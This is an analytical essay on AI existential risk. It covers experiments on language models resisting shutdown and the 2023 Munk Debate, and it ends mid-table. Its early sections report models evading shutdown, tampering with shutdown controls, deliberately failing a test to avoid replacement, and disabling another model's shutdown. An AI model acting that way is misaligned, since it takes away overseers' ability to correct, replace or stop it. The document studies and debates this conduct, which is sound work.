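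Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the inference that an agent is likely to protect itself because doing so is useful. Thorstad argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, since they may include respect for what people want. Resisting shutdown also poses an existential risk only if the agent does so even when continuing would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many goals. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog does not always obey, Thorstad adds, but "he will not eat me".

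Thorstad also criticizes Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's extension of the theorem to trained agents. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behavior in training, however strange the goal looks in new situations. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR (2026)* likewise argues that instrumental convergence holds only for some combinations of ability and goal-directedness. These objections are better than LeCun's appeal to designers' good sense, because they do not depend on anyone foreseeing every trick. However, they assume that the system has learned to care about what people want, and only observation can show whether it has.

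### Whether language models resist shutdown

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems, and the models had to run a command to receive each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above all other instructions.

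Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) attributes the models' behavior to two conflicting orders with no clear priority, which is a simpler explanation than a survival drive. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. It complied 7% of the time with no warning about shutdown, and 84% of the time when they warned it and told it to allow shutdown. When they stated that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

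In the comments, a critic replied that this was still instrumental convergence. The critic argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and allowed it only because they currently give more weight to explicit instructions. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown to finish its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the narrow form explained everything the researchers had seen.

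Russell's robot is also an example of the narrow form. He had said from the start that it had no survival instinct and that its only goal was to deliver the coffee, so the DeepMind result supports his account of the mechanism. It also supports LeCun, because one clear sentence in the prompt had the same effect as the penalty *c*. Grok 4 fits LeCun's view less well, since instructions that were enough for the other models had little effect on it.

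*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) later tested the incentive itself by giving ten models seven realistic office-computing tasks, such as saving a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. When they permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. This is the pattern one would expect from the coffee robot, though much weaker. Most models usually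 left the job unfinished when finishing it meant breaking the rules.

Other results fit the narrow form less well. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the model to decide about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. This rate is not comparable with the 5.1%, because Zhang and colleagues designed most of their scenarios to push models toward self-preservation and also counted models that protested but then complied. Some of the other cases they counted are debatable. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person, which they scored as delay but which a cautious employer might prefer.

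Their paired scenarios are more informative because the two versions differ in only one respect. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. That looks like self-protection even without a task to finish. But models asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair, models defended an ordinary software tool against a cost cut at least as often as they defended themselves. A model that behaves this way is partly protecting itself and partly protecting work or people it has reason to think matter.

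Neither side considered in 2019 that models might resist shutdowns because they imitate people. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes sabotage the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash had disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after positive interactions with it. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that their prompts had never stressed the importance of finishing a task, which makes conflicting orders a less likely cause. According to Fortune, one possibility the researchers raised is that models imitate patterns in human data, including the wish to protect others. If so, the evolutionary argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* is flawed, because language models could learn this behavior from the writings of humans, who evolved, without having evolved themselves.

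All of this evidence comes from staged situations. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They mean that there are signs of it but the tests have serious weaknesses, not that it is improbable. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use. Models may also recognize a test and play along, although Zhang and colleagues found that telling models they were being tested lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

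The differences between models bear most directly on LeCun and Russell's argument. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of runs and its Gemini 4 Argon in 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, while its Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second highest at 61%. Developers can evidently make models that seldom protect themselves, as LeCun said they would, but they have also released models that often do.

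## What the 2023 Munk Debate was about

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, ask their audience to vote on a motion before and after two pairs of speakers debate it. On June 22, 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. Griffiths then moderated about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements.

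### The opening cases

Tegmark spoke first. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, reports his argument that the power of technology grows exponentially, and with it the harm that one accident or attack can do, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. He argued that superhuman AI would continue this trend because it could manipulate and hire people, found companies, do research and improve itself. He then described the same three routes to catastrophe he had described to Griffiths. He also rejected LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe by refining it step by step. He said that may work for weaker technologies but not for one this powerful, presumably because people can learn from an accident only if they survive it.

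LeCun granted that current AI systems may be uncontrollable and could do harm. He proposed a different design, "objective-driven AI", with built-in safety limits. He expected the work to be long and hard, as it had been for turbojets, but saw no reason for it to fail. He also argued in his opening statement for open-source AI, which he compared to Wikipedia, saying that people will trust systems that millions of others can check.

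Bengio began by arguing that the brain is a machine, so nothing in science rules out building another machine as capable. He said computers would also have advantages over brains, since they absorb far more data and can share what they learn. He thought superhuman machines would probably arrive within a few years to a few decades. After that, someone might use one to do enormous harm, or a machine might acquire the goal of preserving itself. Bengio told Griffiths that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, the same point Russell had made to LeCun in 2019. He also said the systems of 2023 had something like intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, and that finding the missing ingredients might take a few years or decades. Models trained to reason before they answer appeared in 2024.

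Mitchell said that a malevolent superintelligence and a well-meaning one that misreads its instructions were both unrealistic for the foreseeable future. She argued that terrorists might cause a disaster with or without AI, since information on making weapons is already online. She said the whole fear rested on speculation. In her interview with Griffiths, she gave an example of how such stories grow. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. According to Mitchell, GPT-4 could not access the web, and a person had typed everything in and suggested hiring someone.

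### Readings of "existential threat"

The motion does not specify how likely the catastrophe has to be. *Munk debate on AI* is a later post on LessWrong, an online forum where many risk proponents write. It quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true. If "poses a threat" only means that the risk is above zero, the motion is easy to defend, but so is a motion that asteroids pose a threat.

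LeCun compared the existential risk (x-risk) from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Karl von Wendt (2023) recalls in the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million and the AI risk above 10%. If Tegmark meant the asteroid risk per year, that comes to about 1 in a million per century. On these numbers, LeCun and Tegmark differ by a factor of at least 100,000, although both accept that the risk from AI is not zero.

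The motion also set no timeframe. Mitchell denied that AI would pose an existential threat soon, but took no position on whether it ever would. LeCun was closer to his opponents on timing than to Mitchell, his partner, since he thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models.

LeCun cared most about whether AI would still be a threat after people took precautions. He told Griffiths that if people could not make advanced AI safe, they would not build it, citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. Bengio replied on stage that if LeCun was proposing safety solutions, he must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could agree with this and still vote against the motion.

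Another ambiguity, which received less attention, was what counts as existential. Before the debate, Griffiths told Mitchell that he had set "a high bar", meaning the end of civilization or damage from which it could never recover. Mitchell described an existential threat more narrowly, as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". Bengio described it more broadly, including cases where people survive but lose control of their future. On stage, Griffiths read out a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, but only after the audience had voted once and the speakers had finished their rebuttals.

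The other ambiguity is whether the threat from "AI research and development" includes what people later do with its products. Tegmark and Bengio counted misuse as part of the threat. Mitchell thought that people using AI to do harm would not make the research itself an existential threat.

| Reading of the motion | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high enough to act on | Yes | Yes | No | No |
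| AI may match or surpass people within about 20 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not through language models | No |
| Advanced AI would be dangerous without special precautions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it were a scaled-up language model | No |
| It will remain dangerous despite likely precautions | Yes, unless governments act | Yes, unless governments act | No | No |
| Misuse of AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No, because defenders will have better AI | Very unlikely |

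LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion, but their reasons conflicted. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 20 years away or less, which contradicted Mitchell's main reason for calm. If Mitchell was right, there was no hurry to design safety into such a system. *Munk debate on AI* states a preference for a second opponent who, like LeCun, expected powerful AI and thought people could easily make it safe. That would have kept the discussion on whether people can make it safe easily. Instead, Tegmark and Bengio had to answer two different cases, and nobody asked LeCun and Mitchell to answer each other.

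Bengio's best-known number from the evening shows how easily people mixed up these questions. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%, but Bengio corrected this in the comments. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop on reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems through rewards. Most of them had little or no exposure to AI safety. Their guess was informal and did not directly address whether superhuman AI would kill anyone.

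### Byrnes's five confusions

Five days after the debate, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supports the motion, published *Munk AI debate* (2023), which lists five ways in which the speakers talked past each other:

1. LeCun took it for granted that people would make AI safe, whereas his opponents wanted everyone to acknowledge the danger so that people would do so.
2. The speakers drifted from whether AI is a threat to when dangerous AI will arrive, or to whether language models will lead to it.
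3. They chose arguments partly for the good or bad feelings these would attach to AI.
4. They drifted to what governments should do.
5. They drifted to which problems most deserve attention.

To explain the confusion about precautions, Byrnes compares AI to fire. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread through modern cities and so are not much of a problem. The fire chief thinks about such fires constantly, because they are rare only as long as someone works to prevent them. A commenter objected that LeCun works on the technology himself, so he is more like a fire chief who finds the job easy than an outside observer.

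Byrnes replied that if everyone on Earth jumped off a cliff at once, humanity would die out, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns against it, because it will never happen. He thinks LeCun sees extinction by AI in much the same way, as something that ordinary behavior and institutions will prevent without special effort. This explains LeCun's position better than anything Byrnes quotes from the stage. It also shows where the position is open to challenge, since a company can profit from releasing an AI system before it knows whether the system is safe, while nobody gains by jumping off a cliff.

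Both sides contributed to the confusion about timing. Tegmark asked his opponents how likely machines were to take over most human tasks within 20 years. Mitchell replied to the pro side by citing failed predictions from the 1950s and 1960s that superintelligent machines were coming. Byrnes points out that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be an existential threat today. He also complains that Bengio nearly conceded that people should worry only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. If Bengio gave that impression, it was a slip, because he had told Griffiths the opposite.

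Mitchell said openly that she was talking about the near future, so she is less guilty of changing the subject here than Byrnes suggests. But dismissing the risk on those grounds required too much certainty. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that perhaps a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years is enough to make AI safety fairly urgent, while dismissing it on grounds of timing requires a chance close to zero. Few people can honestly be that sure about a technology. Another commenter warned that large enough stakes can make almost any remote possibility look urgent. The warning is fair, but it has little force here because a 5% chance is far from remote.

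It is harder to test whether the speakers were appealing to feelings. They brought up the history of weapons, which makes AI sound like a bomb, and past panics over trains and jazz, which make worry about AI sound silly. Neither history is much evidence of how a superhuman machine would behave, and a speaker can pick whichever suits the case. But Byrnes acknowledges that both sides mostly made substantive arguments as well, so this is a complaint about tone.

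The debate drifted into policy. LeCun's opening turned into a case for open-source AI. The pro side argued that developers should have to prove a powerful system safe before selling it, as drug companies do with new medicines. The con side argued that there was no demonstrable existential risk to justify a pause. Byrnes wants people to separate the question of how dangerous AI is from what to do about it. He considers alcoholism a big problem but does not want Prohibition back, and although he thinks AI is very dangerous, he was mildly against a ban on large training runs that others had recently proposed.

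*Munk debate on AI* draws the opposite conclusion and suggests a motion about policy, such as "society should slow down research on AI capabilities." Such a motion would have made the speakers say how large a risk justifies a slowdown, which they mostly avoided doing. But people support or oppose a slowdown for many reasons, including jobs and competition with other countries, so the vote would have revealed less about how dangerous voters thought AI was.

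Finally, Byrnes objects to Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That claim is about how people should spend their attention, and it assumes that the motion is false.

The debaters would have disagreed even without the five confusions. LeCun would still have thought that ordinary engineering would keep AI safe, and Mitchell would still have disagreed with the other three about how far off superhuman AI was.

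### Whether a superintelligent machine would understand what people want

Mitchell had argued against a similar motion two years earlier. In February 2021 she debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast over whether trying to build "true AI" ranks among the gravest existential risks people now face, as CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports her claim that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions, and that a machine that did not would not deserve the name. In Toronto she applied this to an AI that people ask to fix climate change and that wipes out humanity in the process. Her argument has four steps:

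1. A machine smarter than people in all respects has common sense.
2. Common sense includes understanding what people want and why they ask for it.
3. A machine that understands this will not destroy humanity to carry out a request.
4. A machine that does not understand it is not superintelligent, and it would make no sense to give it unchecked power.

The first two steps are reasonable, and today's chatbots support them to a degree, since they usually understand vague requests. The third does not follow, because a machine can know exactly what people want without sharing their goals. Byrnes divides common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of right and wrong, such as that one should not murder a friend and take his belongings. Some sociopaths know that others consider murder wrong but do not care. In the comments on his own article,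 von Wendt adds that evolution gave people a sex drive that led them to reproduce, and that people now understand this but use contraception anyway.

A commenter there thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to give this reply, but they gave part of it on stage. They argued that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm, and that it is naive to expect AI to care about people just because it is smarter. The tests described in the previous section support the reply, because models that deliberately failed a knowledge test when a high score would lead to their replacement presumably understood what the testers wanted.

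However, the reply proves less than some of its users think. It rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Another commenter on von Wendt's article accepted the thesis but pointed out that it implies only that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, not that people are likely to build one. Engineers do not pick a mind at random from all possible minds, and a machine that understands what people want might also care about it. To show that such a machine is likely, a risk proponent needs a further premise about which goals training tends to produce.

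The fourth step depends on people behaving sensibly. Companies now let AI agents run long tasks on their own even though the agents' abilities are still uneven, so machines' limited common sense has not stopped companies from giving them a good deal of freedom.

### The vote

In the first vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Griffiths also asked people whether they might change their minds, and 92% said yes, which he said might be a record for the series. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. The video also showed an unexplained result of 61% to 39%. The organizers then asked the audience to vote by email and later announced a result of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the outcome as "Swing: -3%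 (Con team win)".

Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. But 3 points is the net change, so more people may have changed their minds. The result would have been the same if 15% had turned against the motion and 12% had switched to supporting it.

Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people voted by email, so it is hard to say whether the shift is more than chance. Suppose that 1,000 people voted each time and that the two groups were independent. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray by chance, is then

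√(0.67 × 0.33/1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. A shift of 3 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time.

Many people must have voted both before and after the debate, which makes the comparison between the two votes more precise. If the same 1,000 people had voted both times, with 80 switching to oppose the motion and 50 switching to support it, the net loss of 30 votes would be about 2.6 standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

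Missing votes are a bigger problem, and a larger audience would not have solved it. Even if nobody changed their mind, the second vote would come out at 64% to 36% if 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents answered the email. Such a difference in response rates would not be surprising, since the side that thinks it has won may be keener to vote.

A real shift of 3 points would also be weak evidence of who argued better. If a tenth of each camp switches sides, support falls from 67% to 63.6% because the larger camp loses more people. One commenter on von Wendt's article guessed that when two pairs of equally clever-sounding people disagree, listeners without firm views drift toward 50–50 whatever the pairs say. Another asked whether people had understood the motion when they first voted or were only expressing general unease about AI. Either suggestion is consistent with the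 92% who said they could change their minds.

### How supporters of each side judged it

Von Wendt, who supports the motion, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He still thought they had much stronger arguments, but their opponents came across as quite convincing. He suspected that Mitchell's blunt dismissals had made LeCun look moderate, and that appeals to familiar experience, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology, are easier to follow than arguments about a machine's goals. His opinion of LeCun improved because LeCun recognized how powerful advanced AI would be and that there were things people must not do with it.

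Some skeptics were also unhappy with the debate. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that he opposed the motion before and after the debate but found all four speakers too superficial to be convincing. He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realized. LeCun's request to trust the engineers made him "very nervous", though about more immediate dangers than superintelligence.

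Gans also complained that nobody had mentioned his three reasons for opposing the motion. First, killing everyone would be difficult and would bring a superintelligent machine little benefit. Second, such a machine would have trouble controlling any smarter successor it built, so it might improve itself slowly or not at all. Third, if superintelligences tended to wipe out their makers and spread through space, people should have seen signs of alien ones by now. The second reason is the most interesting because it uses the alignment problem as an argument against rapid self-improvement.

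On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticized the speakers for a lack of evidence. The podcast's *Munk debate on AI commentary* calls the arguments largely speculative and says that Tegmark offered no credible mechanism by which AI would cause human extinction.

One of von Wendt's commenters thought the skeptics had clearly argued better. The commenter liked the skeptics' point that AI could help with other existential risks, admired LeCun's concrete bet against language models, and accused Tegmark of attacking straw men. But the commenter ended up slightly more worried and closer to Bengio's view, because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the commenter already knew and accepted.

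## Whether a risk that cannot be measured deserves attention

Mitchell also argued in Toronto that nobody had any evidence for the danger. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* quotes her phrase "ungrounded speculations". According to Video Highlight, she compared the fear of AI to unfounded fears about vaccines. If people halted vaccination because of speculation, they would lose its benefits, and she thought the same would happen with AI in science, medicine and education. In 2024 she told the newspaper El País that the claim was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative", as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report. Her argument has three premises:

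1. People should act on a claimed danger only if scientific evidence supports it.
2. No scientific evidence supports the claim that AI could wipe out humanity.
3. Acting on the claim anyway would be costly, because people would lose benefits and neglect real harms.

The vaccine comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. Doctors can call rumors about a vaccine unfounded because its makers tested it on thousands of volunteers before they could sell it, but nobody has run such a trial on superhuman AI.

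Tegmark asked skeptics for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat, and one of von Wendt's commenters accused him of reversing the burden of proof. Tegmark and Mitchell were applying different standards of evidence, and neither could meet the other's.

### Aliens, teapots and asteroids

Byrnes disputes the first premise. He imagines that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships that comes closer to Earth every year. Nobody has a mathematical model, checked against past data, of how often alien fleets destroy planets. Yet he argues that everyone would agree the aliens might wipe us out, and that it would be wrong to say "the probability is obviously negligible". Byrnes considers building a model by counting how often one species on Earth has wiped out another. But he thinks anyone who accepts that as evidence about aliens should accept it about advanced AI too, since such an AI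 would have much in common with a new intelligent species.

The example shows that a danger can be serious before anyone can measure it, but not that AI is such a danger, because everyone in the story can see the fleet. Mitchell could answer that nobody has seen a superintelligent machine and that chatbots are not an early sign of one.

Bengio challenged Mitchell's second premise on stage. He said there was no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but clear evidence that AI systems were becoming more intelligent. (The philosopher Bertrand Russell used a teapot to argue that people who make claims nobody can disprove must supply the proof.) Bengio's point has become stronger since 2023 because the systems have improved so much. But their improvement is evidence that AI will be powerful, and Mitchell's demand for evidence also applies to the claim that powerful AI would turn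 on people or escape their control.

LeCun accepted that nobody could disprove the frightening scenarios, but his comparison with asteroids implies a risk of roughly 1 in a million per century, while Tegmark's estimate was 10% or more. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking the large rocks that pass near the Earth. Neither LeCun nor Tegmark had such a record for AI. Mitchell refused to give a number, von Wendt recalls. But "very unlikely" is itself a rough estimate, and nobody can know that the probability is tiny if it can't be measured.

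A small doubt can also raise the estimate a lot. Suppose LeCun is 99% sure that the risk from AI is as small as the asteroid risk and allows a 1% chance that Tegmark's 10% is right. His overall estimate should then be at least 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the asteroid risk for a whole century. To keep the asteroid figure, he must be almost completely certain that his opponents are wrong.

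### How the stakes shift the burden of proof

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Courts demand strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is terrible. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one is terrible. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so dismissing the risk requires a far better case than taking it seriously.

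Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Managers had overruled engineers who warned against the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to base its figure on. Price concedes that those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries people.

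Price also answers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which holds that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is true, but Mitchell disputes the basis for those estimates.

A simple calculation shows how far the principle reaches. Suppose a safety research program costs $10 billion and would remove a hundredth of whatever extinction risk AI poses. Count each of 8 billion lives as worth $1 million, and leave out future generations. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the program, its expected benefit is

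*p* × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion = *p* × $80 trillion.

The program pays for itself if *p* is above 1 in 8,000. At the asteroid's probability of 1 in a million per century, it would bring only $80 million in benefits and waste nearly all the money. At Tegmark's estimate of 10%, it would bring $8 trillion. The unworried forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing with worried ones in 2023 ended at 0.12%. At that probability the benefit would be about $96 billion, still well above the cost. So even people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely have reason to pay for research.

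An expensive measure needs a larger risk to justify it. A slowdown that cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and also removed a hundredth of the risk would make sense only if *p* were above 12.5%. Price's principle is therefore a good answer to people who want to stop discussing extinction, but it cannot by itself justify a slowdown, which depends on the cost, how much the slowdown reduces the risk and how large the risk is.

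### Probabilities that vary a thousandfold

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because they think nobody knows *p* well enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by Alexander and his colleagues, quotes the main passages. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize two ways to ground a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. They argue that AI extinction has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

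Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when research might still show that it is really zero. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, that risk is not speculative, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet and no measurement will settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative because it rests on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to be false.

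The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, develops the case for a policy of resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators can use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These steps are useful whether or not an attack involves AI, so people can take them without first agreeing on how likely such an attack is.

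Narayanan and Kapoor would require a much stronger case for restricting what AI companies may release. They think the case should be stronger still when a measure responds to predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. In an earlier attempt to restrict information, the first draft of a 1995 Senate bill, after the Oklahoma City bombing, would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor want strong evidence before AI is restricted, while Price would take precautions before the risk is confirmed. The two views are compatible as long as the precautions restrict nobody.

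Resilience has limits, though. Nearly all the examples in the essay concern people who use AI to attack others. The essay offers much less against an AI system that its makers no longer control, and recovery plans don't help after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that governments have invested little in resilience so far, because it requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

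### Alexander's objections

Alexander and his colleagues deny that "speculative" risks are a separate kind of risk. They point out that nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. The historical rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and pressed the button, so forecasters have to use judgment, as they do with AI. Either risk could also depend largely on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

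No sharp line separates risks that can be measured from those that cannot, but a difference of degree can still matter. The two groups that argued about AI in 2023 finished with risk estimates more than 160-fold apart, compared with a tenfold gap for nuclear war. A gap that wide can lead one group to think a policy is clearly worthwhile and the other to think it is a waste.

Alexander and his colleagues next accept the distinction but deny that speculative risks can wait. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a global pandemic. The other observed that most of the world changes slowly most of the time and doubted that the worst would happen. Alexander and his colleagues recall that people called a pandemic speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as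 that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. They think it is a mistake to respond to great uncertainty by acting as if safety were certain.

Some AI risk proponents compare AI to COVID and anticipate the complaint that they have picked a scare that came true over the many that didn't, such as the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. They answer that they want people to weigh each case with the best judgment available. This is sensible advice, but COVID was easier to judge than AI because pandemics had happened before and anyone could watch the number of infections double. The abilities of AI systems are also growing visibly, but nobody has a comparable count of AI systems that escaped control and did great harm.

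The two sides also talk past each other on this question. Alexander and his colleagues take Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay to mean that policymakers should not focus on speculative risks, although they note that it never says so explicitly. The essay calls for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal". An example from Alexander and his colleagues fits that advice, since astronomers who saw a 2% chance of an impact kept measuring until they knew. The real disagreement is about what to do in the meantime, in case dangerous AI arrives before the research is finished.

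Alexander and his colleagues make a stronger argument when they accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of inconsistency. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI may erode social trust or weaken democracy, and nobody has a precise model of those risks either. The lack of a model can't justify neglecting the risk of extinction unless it also justifies neglecting the risks that concern Narayanan and Kapoor.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan yet for what comes after the world they describe, because people will be better placed to prepare once that world arrives. They compare planning further ahead to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander and his colleagues guess from this comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the next stage in 50 to 100 years, and argue that even then it would be worth starting now. People today wish that earlier generations had built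 nuclear power plants and houses, borrowed less, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. But all four problems were already visible decades ago, so these examples support acting early on known problems better than they support planning for machines whose design nobody knows. How much this matters depends mostly on how soon such machines arrive, which the two camps also dispute.

### The distraction argument

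Mitchell told El País that a focus on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". In her closing statement in Toronto, she accused Hinton of playing down bias and misinformation in favor of the idea that AI will take over. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Supporters of this view usually make both an empirical claim, that talk of extinction reduces the attention, money or lawmaking that goes to present harms, and a moral claim that present harms deserve those things more.

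Neither claim bears on whether AI could destroy humanity. If every newspaper stopped covering AI bias and wrote only about extinction, the probability of extinction would stay roughly the same. The moral claim depends partly on that probability. Byrnes says that if the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is above 10%, as he believes, it deserves attention even if other serious problems get less, and if it is "1-in-a-gazillion", nobody should spend any time on it. Someone could still argue that people who suffer now have a special claim to help, but they would need to say how large a risk to everyone that claim outweighs.

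Byrnes also complains that by this logic every issue distracts from every other, so climate change distracts from obesity and obesity from political violence. In the comments on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, he suspects that the argument is partly political, because promoting a cause also raises the status of the people behind it. That may partly explain why the dispute is so heated, but it applies to both camps and doesn't show that the empirical claim is false.

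### Testing whether people get distracted

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

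The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
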